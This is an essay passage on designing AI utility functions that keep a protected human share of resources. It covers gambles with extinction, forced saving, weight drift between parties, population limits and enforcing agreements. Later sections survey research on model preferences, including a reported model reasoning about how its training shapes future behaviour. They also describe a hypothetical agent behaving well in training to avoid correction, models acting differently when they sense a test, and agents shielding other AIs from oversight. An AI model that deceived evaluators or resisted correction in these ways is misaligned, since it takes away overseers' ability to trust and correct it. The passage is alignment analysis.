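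Yudkowsky considers a decoy. The designer tells the AI that the worst possible event is for a certain string of characters to appear on a piece of paper. If the sign of the AI's utility function flips, the AI fills the universe with such pieces of paper, which kills humans but doesn't torture them. Like other surrogate goals, the decoy is something the AI has a reason to remove. Yudkowsky suggests choosing an event that would occasionally happen anyway, so that the AI has a reason to keep caring about it. The decoy works only if the whole function flips. If an error reverses just the part that concerns humans, the AI will ignore the decoy and make people suffer.

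For early systems, he prefers the more basic solution of never giving the AI a complete account of human values, especially not of fates worse than death. People labeling examples for it would put death and everything worse in the same category.

The capped utility function from earlier comes close to this if it measures both human welfare and other value by the resources devoted to them, which cannot fall below zero. A reversed agent would leave both with nothing. Humanity would die out, but the agent would gain nothing by making anyone suffer first. A rival could also extort no more by threatening torture than death. The drawback is that an agent with this function has no preference between a quick extinction and a cruel one.

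Armstrong proposed another function, which Baumann quotes with approval. It assigns 1 to one excellent outcome, −1 to a different excellent outcome, and 0 to everything else. Under certain assumptions about which combinations of outcomes are possible, both maximising and minimising it lead to something good. But a rescue that saved nine-tenths of humanity would score 0, the same as extinction, so the function is little use to an agent that cannot achieve either excellent outcome.

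A designer could keep the capped function and add an absolute prohibition on torture. The agent would then have a reason to avoid cruelty without giving suffering a score. But the prohibition would have to describe torture well enough for the agent to recognise it, which would put back some of the information Yudkowsky wants to leave out.

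## Keeping the share under a patient agent that takes risks

The designs so far mostly divide resources once, but a long-run optimiser keeps making choices for billions of years. A division that looks fair at the start may not survive those choices, even if nobody threatens or cheats anyone. The agent may gamble with human survival to gain more for other ends, or put off human consumption so long that people now alive never benefit from their share.

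### The doubling gamble

Suppose human welfare is already close to its ceiling, so it adds a fixed amount W to the agent's utility. Other ends add r, which is proportional to the resources they get. The agent is considering a project with a 99% chance of doubling r and a 1% chance of destroying everything, humans included. Without the project, utility is W + r. With it, expected utility is

0.99(W + 2r) = 0.99W + 1.98r.

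The project scores higher whenever 0.98r is more than 0.01W, which means whenever W is below 98r.

Humans are therefore safe only while the agent has little to gain from risking their lives. In the earlier design that gave humans one galaxy, W equalled the value of about 72,000 galaxies devoted to other ends. The agent would refuse the project until it had about 735 galaxies, and accept any such project from then on. Doubling its galaxies 24 times this way would carry a 21% chance of killing everyone. If every project succeeded, the agent would have more than 12 billion galaxies, but humans would gain almost nothing.

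A larger W only postpones the first gamble. Letting W grow in proportion to r doesn't help either, because the project would then double both terms and score 1.98 times as much as doing nothing.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell a story with the same structure in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

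"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, it is better to give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes acceptable to pass up a gain of any size to avoid a slight increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C, which is impossible with a utility function. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value is unbounded and timid if it is bounded.

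The function W + r is reckless if r has no limit. The 20 billion galaxies within reach don't guarantee a limit, because the agent can't be sure of that figure. If it gave one chance in a billion to new physics that opened up 10²⁰ galaxies, it would risk everything we can now reach to pursue that chance. Averaging a bounded function with an unbounded one would not fix this. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we handle moral uncertainty with expected utility, any confidence in a reckless theory makes us reckless.

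### Changing how the agent values the rest

The obvious response is to make the value of other ends level off too. The table shows how large the human term W must be for the agent to refuse the doubling project, if losing everything scores 0.

| Value of other ends | r = 1 | r = 100 | r = 10,000 | r = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, r | 98 | 9,800 | 980,000 | 98 million |
| Square root, √r | 40 | 400 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
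| Logarithm, ln r | 69 | 64 | 59 | 55 |
| Bounded, 1 − e^(−r) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The square root fails in the same way as the linear function, but more slowly. With the logarithm, doubling the agent's resources always adds the same amount of utility, but the agent has more to lose as it grows, so it becomes more cautious. The bounded agent refuses the project at large r even if it puts no value on humans, because its utility is already close to the maximum.

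"Risk-averse" fits three of these four functions, so a designer has to specify the curve. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to train language models towards a bounded curve, using a short constitution written in the first person. Because the term is so vague, every version of the constitution includes the exact formula as well as a general description of caution.

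The point at which the agent's utility curve levels off also affects whether it would take from humans. In Forethought's example, a risk-averse AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10. If its curve leveled off at a tenth of the amount, it would steal the $10. Likewise, an agent that gained no further utility from other ends beyond a single galaxy might take small, nearly certain gains at humans' expense.

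A curve that bends late enough to avoid this still conflicts with the reason for leaving most resources to other ends. A designer who cares about digital minds presumably thinks the ten-billionth galaxy of happy minds matters as much as the first. Suppose the bounded function reaches 63% of its ceiling at one billion galaxies. It then reaches 99% at 4.6 billion, so the agent would give up the other 15 billion to avoid a 1% risk of losing everything.

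The finite bonus M described earlier is a better compromise. It keeps the value of other ends linear and limits the extra risk of extinction to 1/M over the whole future, however many gambles the agent takes. The agent needs an M of 49 to refuse every doubling project, because v, the fraction of all resources that go to other ends, can double only if it starts at a half or less.

To keep the total below the requirement's limit of 0.01%, M must be about 10,000. On the guarding curve used earlier, with c at one in a million, the agent would then use 10% of all resources to protect humans. It would also give a blackmailer everything, unless it had a policy of refusing such demands. The designer should also cap v at 1, in case new physics provides far more resources than anyone expected.

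### The saving problem

A patient agent can keep people poor without putting them at any risk. Economists study this with a standard growth model in which a planner decides each year how much to let people consume and how much to reinvest. Let i be the yearly return on capital, d the planner's impatience (the yearly rate at which it discounts later welfare), and θ the curvature of welfare, the same measure as e in the group formula.

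A unit that the planner saves for a year becomes 1 + i units. People will be richer by then, so each unit does them less good, and the planner also gives later welfare slightly less weight. Under the best plan, these effects cancel out:

i = d + θ × growth of consumption.

Consumption therefore grows at (i − d)/θ a year. Capital has to grow at the same rate, so the planner reinvests that fraction of capital and people consume the rest of the return:

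fraction of capital consumed each year = i − (i − d)/θ.

The table uses a 30% return and 0.1% impatience. The last column assumes the planner takes over today's economy, with output of about $14,000 a person.

| Curvature, θ | Fraction of income consumed | Growth of consumption | First year's consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 15% | $7,000 |
| 1.5 | 34% | 20% | $4,700 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 27% | $1,300 |
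| 1 | 0.3% | 30% | $47 |
| 0.9 | No best plan exists | | |

At θ = 1, people would wait 19 years to reach the consumption they could have had from the start by spending all the income. This delay is optimal by the planner's standard because a unit saved for 50 years at this return grows to about 3.3 million units, while impatience reduces their value by only 5%. At θ = 0.9, postponing consumption is always an improvement, so the planner never lets anyone consume anything.

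Nobody can live on $47 a year, but the formula contains no subsistence level, so a designer would have to add one.

Returns of 30% cannot last. An economy that uses 20 terawatts today and grows at 30% a year would need the entire output of the Milky Way after 186 years, yet light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Once expansion slows to a speed that physics allows, the reward for waiting falls. A few decades of high returns would still be long enough to ruin the lives of people now alive.

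The function h/(h + s), which represented satiable human wants in the bargaining examples, works particularly badly here. Its curvature is 2h/(h + s), which is practically zero when h is far below s. If s is two galaxies, everyone alive today is on the straight part of the curve. A planner that applied the function to each year's consumption would keep reinvesting until humans could consume resources on the scale of a galaxy, so it might have no reason to feed anyone this year, even though the function divides the universe sensibly.

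The simplest remedy is a floor on each person's consumption in every year, which the agent must meet before it invests. Another is to let people own their share and decide how much to save. That prevents forced saving, but the human share can shrink relative to the total. If humans start with half of all capital and spend all their income, while the other party reinvests everything at 30% a year, compounded continuously, humans will own about 0.25% after 20 years. The human share should therefore be a claim on particular resources, such as a named galaxy, rather than a percentage of today's capital.

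### Welfare functions for a transformative AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same kind of model to study transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.) They assume that growth will accelerate greatly only if AI takes over the most important decisions, and then consider what the AI might maximise. Their utility functions count only human welfare, so Growiec and Prettner are testing whether humans would do well even under an agent with no other ends.

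A Benthamite AI maximises total welfare. If it controls population as well as consumption, it creates as many people as it can, with lives barely worth living. A Millian AI maximises average welfare, which favours a small population. It could bring this about by anything from birth control to killing. Growiec and Prettner also describe a Rawlsian AI, which maximises the welfare of the worst-off person and redistributes consumption until everyone consumes the same amount.

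Intermediate functions multiply welfare by N^ν, where N is the number of people and ν lies between 0 (Millian) and 1 (Benthamite). For example, suppose a fixed stock of resources could keep a million people at bare subsistence, and a person's welfare is the logarithm of their consumption, measured in multiples of subsistence. The agent then does best when that logarithm equals 1/ν.

| Weight on numbers, ν | Consumption per person | Population |
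|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times subsistence | 370,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 135,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 45 |
| 0 | As high as possible | As few as possible |

No value of ν is obviously right, and a small change in it would determine whether most of the population existed. It seems wiser not to let the agent choose the number of people.

If population grows at a steady rate n whatever the AI does, the model becomes simpler, because the planner replaces its impatience d with d − νn. A Benthamite planner with 3% impatience and 1% population growth behaves as if its impatience were 2%. In the saving example, impatience was 0.1%, so population growth of 0.1% would reduce a Benthamite planner's effective impatience to zero, and at θ = 1 it would let people consume nothing.

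Growiec and Prettner also calculate how large a risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year.

| Curvature, θ | 5% impatience | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 45% | 69% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.0013% | 0.0012% | 0.0007% | 0.0002% |

At θ = 0.7, the same growth rate, and impatience of 1% to 5%, the planner would accept any risk short of certain death, because a successful gamble would bring infinite welfare. Above θ = 1, human welfare has an upper limit, and faster growth only brings people to that limit sooner.

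Patience can raise or lower the risk that a planner tolerates, depending on the curvature θ that the designer chooses. Growiec and Prettner comment that a more patient population would accept a higher risk, and their figures support this at θ = 1, where the tolerated risk approaches 94% as impatience disappears. At θ = 1.5 and 2, patience mostly lowers the tolerated risk. A patient planner with bounded welfare expects people to be nearly satiated for most of the future with or without AI, so it has little to gain from the gamble and a very long future to lose.

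Extinction may also come later. With 3% impatience and 30% growth, the planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone eventually, provided that people had at least 42 years first at θ = 1, or 196 years at θ = 1.5. In another scenario, the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, perhaps because growth has dangerous side effects that the AI fails to address. If the risk is ε times that logarithm and consumption grows at rate g from the subsistence level, humanity's expected lifespan is

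√(π/(2εg)).

With ε at one in ten thousand, that is about 950 years at 1.75% growth and 230 years at 30%. The yearly risk would be easy to overlook because it stays small for a long time.

In these models, a single number, θ, determines both how willing the planner is to make present people poorer than later ones and how willing it is to gamble with extinction. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the two attitudes may differ. Economists have a more general way of modeling preferences that separates them. A designer would probably want to separate them too, since a strong dislike of extinction need not imply any particular view about saving.

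### When the better predictor gains weight

A further threat to the human share comes from disagreement about facts. Harsanyi's weighted sum is the right rule only if the parties agree about probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove what takes its place when they don't. They look for a Pareto-optimal policy, one that leaves no Pareto improvement available when each party judges by its own beliefs. At every step, such an agent must maximise

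w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability that party 1 originally assigned to everything the agent has since observed, and E₁ is the utility that party 1 now expects. P₂ and E₂ are the corresponding values for party 2. A party whose beliefs predicted the observations well therefore gains weight.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

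No fixed weights can produce that policy. The robot always gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below a third, cuts the cake in half if it is between a third and two-thirds, and gives Alice everything if it is above two-thirds. At exactly a third or two-thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these options, but one party still does worse than under the bet. In an earlier version of the paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) interprets the shifting weights as a way of settling bets. If both parties would still like to make another bet, the policy isn't Pareto-optimal.

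This could be disastrous for humans, because the other party may be a civilisation of digital minds that predict almost everything better. Suppose both sides start with equal weights, and the agent makes 20 observations, each of which humans had given a probability of 0.5 and the other party 0.9. The human weight is then (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 8 millionths, of the other party's.

To see how that affects the human share, suppose again that humans value h galaxies at h/(h + s), where s is two galaxies, and that the other party values resources linearly.

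| Observations | Human weight relative to the other party's | Galaxies for humans | Fraction of the most humans could want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200,000 | 99.999% |
| 20 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 560 | 99.6% |
| 30 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 28 | 93% |
| 39 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 5% |
| 40 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | None | 0% |

Human wants level off, so the first 30 observations do little damage, but ten more leave humans with nothing. An agent that observes the world for billions of years would reach 40 observations almost immediately.

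Humans may avoid this loss, because the theorem applies only when the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If humans knew that digital minds were better forecasters, they could adopt the digital minds' predictions. The two sides would then give every observation the same probability, and the weights would never change. Some people would surely keep trusting their own judgment, though, and they would lose their share.

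Critch lists other gaps in the theorem. It doesn't account for what each party could get without a deal, and a policy that ignores one party entirely can still be Pareto-optimal. A party might also trade some of its weight for information or misreport its beliefs to gain an advantage.

A designer could avoid the problem by fixing the weights and having the agent use its own probabilities for everything. But both sides may then find the deal less attractive when they make it. Alice and Bob, for example, each expect 20 instead of 27. Critch and Russell worry that parties who cannot agree on a shared AI will race to build separate ones.

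That drawback seems acceptable here. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and the equal split produces 40. Both sides prefer the bet only because at least one of them is wrong. A party's welfare also shouldn't count for more because that party is good at prediction. And if the agent uses its own probabilities, it will protect humans from the dangers it has most reason to expect, including those that humans have failed to notice.

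A less rigid design would let the weights shift but keep the human weight at or above one millionth of the other party's. In this example, humans would always keep about 200 galaxies and 99% of what they could want, and the two sides could bet with the rest.

### Population growth inside a fixed share

Even a secure share can become too small if the population keeps growing. The requirement set out earlier gave eight billion people one galaxy, or about twelve stars each, and let them pass their claims on to their descendants. If people could use all the light from the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, the galaxy could support about 4 × 10³² people at the standard of living worked out earlier from a $500,000 income. At 1% growth a year, the population would reach that number in about 5,200 years. About 700 years later, people would have only enough energy for food.

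A bigger share would barely postpone the food limit. All 20 billion reachable galaxies would add only 2,400 years, even if people could get to them instantly. To last a billion years within one galaxy, the population can't grow by more than about 0.000006% a year on average.

The agent shouldn't enforce this. An agent that has to keep everyone above a minimum has an easier task if fewer people are born, and it could discourage births without anyone noticing. A designer would need to forbid it from influencing birth rates and leave the rules to people.

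Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They suggest that societies would surely restrict its use, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits. They use this case to test limits on digital minds, since a rule we would accept for humans with the same abilities may be acceptable for machines too.

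A bond would suit the human share well. Suppose each child had to start life with a claim to at least a thousandth of a star. A person with twelve stars could then found a family of up to 12,000 living members, and further births would have to wait for deaths or a gift from another family. Large families would use up their own resources rather than their neighbours'. Their descendants might fairly complain that they had inherited less than others because of choices they didn't make, but they would still have far more energy than anyone has today.

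### Keeping the agreement

Even a well-designed share depends on the stronger side keeping the deal, which Shulman and Bostrom considered the harder problem. Critch and Russell raise a similar doubt about agreements that settle bets, because a party has less reason to honour the contract once it knows it has lost.

A small human share gives the other side less to gain by breaking the agreement. If that side values resources linearly and humans have one galaxy out of 20 billion, seizing it would increase the other side's resources by only one part in 20 billion. It would leave humans alone if the attempt carried even a slightly larger risk of losing everything. If humans held 1%, the risk would have to be about 1% to deter it. This deterrent fails if the other side is so powerful that it runs almost no risk of losing. Forethought recognises the same limit on its plan to pay AIs not to rebel,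 since payment can't deter an AI that is almost certain to win.

The agreement therefore needs supporters who would keep it even if they could break it safely. The contented majority of digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom propose would have to pass on its support to every generation it designs. Suppose 90% of digital minds support the agreement at first, and each new generation replaces 1% of the remaining supporters with opponents. Supporters would lose their majority after 59 generations, which might take less than a century if minds are replaced every year or so.

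Different rates of reproduction could be just as damaging. If supporters' numbers grow at 10% a year and opponents' at 20%, a 90% majority disappears in 22 years. Protecting the agreement therefore requires the same limits on copying that protect a welfare budget, as well as a rule that a mind's copies share its vote.

As with extinction, even a very small constant risk would eventually destroy the agreement. To keep the total risk below 0.01%, the risk could start at 0.005% in the first century and halve in each century after that. Nobody knows how to build an institution that becomes more reliable so steadily, and few human constitutions have lasted even three centuries.

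Making the terms impossible to change would remove some of these risks and create others. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI whose goals match ours when it takes over but which later resists correction. If its activities turn out to release a pollutant that slowly kills people, it will carry on, because nobody knew about the pollutant when its goals were fixed. An agreement that nobody can amend has the same weakness, but if people can amend it, a skilled persuader could talk them into weakening it. A designer might let amendments that increase human protection take effect after a short delay, and require a much longer delay, perhaps several generations, for any that reduce it.

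## Putting such a function into an AI and checking it

Every design so far assumes that someone can write a utility function and give it to an agent, but nobody builds today's leading AI systems that way. Developers train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers and written principles. Each step adjusts billions of numbers called parameters. No single parameter represents the value of human welfare, so developers have to test the finished model to discover its preferences.

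Even training text that nobody chose for its values can affect those preferences. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that varied in how much it discussed AI and whether the AIs in it behaved well or badly. These differences affected how aligned the finished models were. Stories about machines that cheat people out of their share might therefore make such machines slightly more likely, whatever function the designer intended.

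### Writing the human term or learning it from people

A designer can specify the human term directly or have the agent learn it from people. The earlier functions mostly specify it directly, since they measure human welfare by resources, which an agent can count. Direct specification works less well for deciding what makes a life good. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no set of written rules can capture human values, partly because people do not know their own. He describes an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many then explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard also notes that translation programs became more accurate when they learned from large samples of real language instead of following linguists' rules.

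He proposes building two AIs. The first only observes people and builds a statistical model of the world, including a model of each person. While it does this, each person talks to a separate assistant that deals with nobody else, so no assistant learns enough about society to manipulate it. The second AI acts. To judge a possible future, it lets each person's model explore that future in a simulation and score it from 0 to 1. Its utility is the average score.

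The scores come from people as they are now. If they came from people in the imagined future, the AI could get high scores by altering everyone's brains to make them easy to please. For a similar reason, only the scores of people alive at the start count, so the AI gains nothing by creating new people who are easily satisfied. Anyone who dies scores 0.

Hibbard admits that there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's scores, and defends the scale as a version of "one person, one vote". He also considers following the philosopher John Rawls and maximising the lowest score. As a compromise, he prefers to apply a concave function to each score before averaging. For example, one plan might give everyone a life they score at 0.85, while another might give nine-tenths of people a perfect life and kill the rest.

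| Rule | Everyone scores 0.85 | Nine-tenths score 1, one-tenth die | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.85 | 0.90 | Let a tenth die |
| Average of square roots | 0.92 | 0.90 | Spare everyone |
| Lowest score | 0.85 | 0 | Spare everyone |

Maximising the lowest score fails if one person scores every future at 0, because the lowest score is then 0 whatever the AI does. Maximising the sum of the scores' square roots avoids this but protects people only weakly. If everyone scored the safe plan at 0.8, the AI would let a tenth of them die to raise the others' scores to 1.

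Digital minds have no vote, so they matter only as far as people care about them. Let h be the human share and s, as before, two galaxies' worth of resources. Suppose that 99% of people score a future at h/(h + s), and 1% score it by the fraction of resources that goes to digital minds. The AI maximises

0.99 × h/(h + s) + 0.01 × (1 − h).

Humans then get 0.01% of the universe, or two million galaxies, and digital minds get the rest. But if 1% of all people leave the majority and judge futures only by how large a share humans get, they cancel out the minority that cares about digital minds, and humans get everything. So if an AI learns its utility function from people, a few voters with linear values can decide what happens to most of the universe.

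Hibbard accepts that nobody could compute his equations exactly, even with all the resources in the universe, and that the design is very intrusive. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried something similar on a small scale. They used American census data to simulate a citizens' assembly, collected its members' preferences and changed a language model's preferences to match. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations the training had not covered.

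### What present models seem to prefer

To measure a model's preferences, Mazeika and colleagues show it two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and ask which it would prefer. The model must answer "A" or "B". They repeat the question with the options in both orders, then give each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x) that best explain the answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

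Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability. It is 50% when the averages are equal and 84% when they differ by one unit of the combined spread.

Across 23 models and 500 outcomes, the larger models' answers fitted a utility function better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A). When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

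The researchers then compared different quantities of the same good. They found that the utility of N units often closely fitted a × ln N + b, where a and b depend on the good. If two goods have the same a, one unit of the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) units of the second. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The model's own well-being also ranked above a middle-class American's, and other AIs' well-being ranked above that of some humans.

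The logarithm is a strange way to value lives, because it makes saving two people instead of one count as much as saving two million instead of one million. This pattern may reflect how models answer questionnaires more than how they would act.

A critic who reran part of the experiment suspected that models were treating the options as news. It is good news when someone in Nigeria recovers from malaria, but the same report from the United States is surprising because the person had malaria at all, which might mean an outbreak. A reader could prefer the Nigerian news without valuing American lives any less. When the critic made it clear that choosing one group meant the other would die, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. One of the original researchers replied that the question was meant to be about states of the world, but also reported that exchange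 rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering.

Later studies also found that a question's wording affects how models answer. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever kills one person to save several. The original study had suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models were more utilitarian than GPT-4o. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers to the trolley problem 99% to 100% of the time once the question no longer asked for advice or named the scenario.

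Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same choices to five models in five contexts: answering a bare question, and writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for one pair in ten it was at least 22 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

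The effect of this instability depends on the curve. When human wants level off as in the bargaining examples, the human share grows with the square root of the weight on humans, so a 2.47-fold change in the weight changes the share by a factor of about 1.6. If both sides' values were linear, the same change could shift all the universe's resources from one side to the other.

It is also unclear whether these preferences work as goals. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found similarly coherent preferences in seven models, then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable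 from chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to write better entries.

A long-run optimiser would surely have worked harder for the better prize. These models seem to have consistent preferences about outcomes but little drive to bring about the ones they prefer, at least by writing better. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations, so the preferences may still influence what models recommend.

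*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five models treated another AI in seven working situations. None of the situations made a model choose between a human's welfare and an AI's, but in some the model was asked to do something that might harm the other AI. When the task was to build an experiment that put an AI in an impossible situation, some models gave the AI a way to leave, though nobody had asked them to. Claude Opus 4.8 did this 29% of the time, GPT-5.5 18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. The researchers saw no covert sabotage of the experiments. Claude and Gemini also treated models from their own family better than others.

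This concern for other AIs could become a problem in an agent meant to devote most of the universe to digital minds. Cassel and colleagues note that confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown may all harm an AI that has welfare, yet people rely on these measures to control AIs. An agent that cares about other AIs may therefore have a motive to shield them from human oversight, although nobody has shown that this happens in current models. A designer could leave the effects of oversight out of the term for digital minds, but the agent would then ignore any real suffering that oversight causes.

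### Whether an installed goal lasts

Hibbard proves that an idealised agent with unlimited computing power would not choose to change its utility function. But he wants his AI to relearn people's values periodically, so that it does not lock in outdated ones. He therefore makes relearning a fixed step in the program, so the agent does it even when it scores poorly under the current function. An agent that can foresee the next update may still have a reason to influence what people want beforehand, so that the new function resembles the old one.

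Current models show hints of preferring to keep their values. Mazeika and colleagues described to models futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. These were stated preferences, and the researchers say they do not show that present models actively resist change.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, comes closer to showing how a model might resist. While reading records of routine tests, Højmark and Newman noticed the language model GLM-5.3 reasoning about its own training. It sometimes considered that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to do this,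 and the tests did not mention training.

In these examples, the model seemed to think it was protecting goals its developers wanted. The same reasoning could preserve a mistaken goal. If an agent had learned to give humans a thousandth of what the designer intended, it might behave generously throughout training to avoid being corrected, then follow its real goal afterwards. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. They want researchers to look for it throughout training, because checking only the finished model might be too late.

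Tests of finished models already have a related weakness. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has affected the results of some alignment evaluations. A model that protects humans in every test might therefore behave differently when it controls real resources.

Goals might also persist from one model to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI writes its behavioural guidelines for models up to three months ahead and that Anthropic expects its constitution for Claude to change in important ways, but it argues that the behaviour developers choose now will have a large influence on later, more powerful models. A balance between human and AI interests that a company chose for a chatbot could then become the default for a far more powerful system.

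### A checklist for a proposed function

Before training anything, a designer can do some checking on paper by changing one assumption at a time and seeing whether humans end up with almost nothing or with everything. The table applies this method to the vote in which 99% of people care about what humans get and 1% care about digital minds.

| What to vary | Change to try | Result |
|---|---|---|
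| Efficiency ratio | From 120 to a million billion | No change, since the 1% score resources, not welfare |
| Total resources | From one star to 2 trillion galaxies | Humans get nothing below about 0.02 galaxies, everything from there to 194 galaxies, and 0.001% at 2 trillion |
| Definition of human | Give each digital mind a vote | Humans get nothing once about 8 × 10¹⁹ digital minds vote for their own side |
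| Threat | A 1% risk of human extinction unless the AI pays | The AI would give up practically everything meant for digital minds |
| Time horizon | Relearn values after the minority shrinks | Humans get 1% if one person in a million still cares about digital minds, and everything if nobody does |

The result for total resources is the most surprising, because the function looks sensible when there are 20 billion galaxies to divide. As in the saving problem, people on this curve need two galaxies to be half satisfied. An AI that controls only the solar system therefore satisfies the minority and has almost no reason to keep the majority alive. Real people would score their own survival much higher than this curve does, so the curve must be wrong at small scales.

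Suppose instead that one star's worth of resources would half satisfy everyone. Humans would then get about two galaxies, and would get nothing only if the AI controlled less than a hundredth of a star. But the AI would still give in to the threat, and by Bostrom's figures, eight million stars could support enough digital voters to leave humans with nothing. The designer would have to fix those two failures separately and rerun all five checks after each fix, because a change that makes humans safer can also raise the ransom.

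A trained model has no visible formula whose numbers testers can change, so they would have to turn each row into realistic decisions, present them in several contexts and compare what the model does with what it says it prefers.
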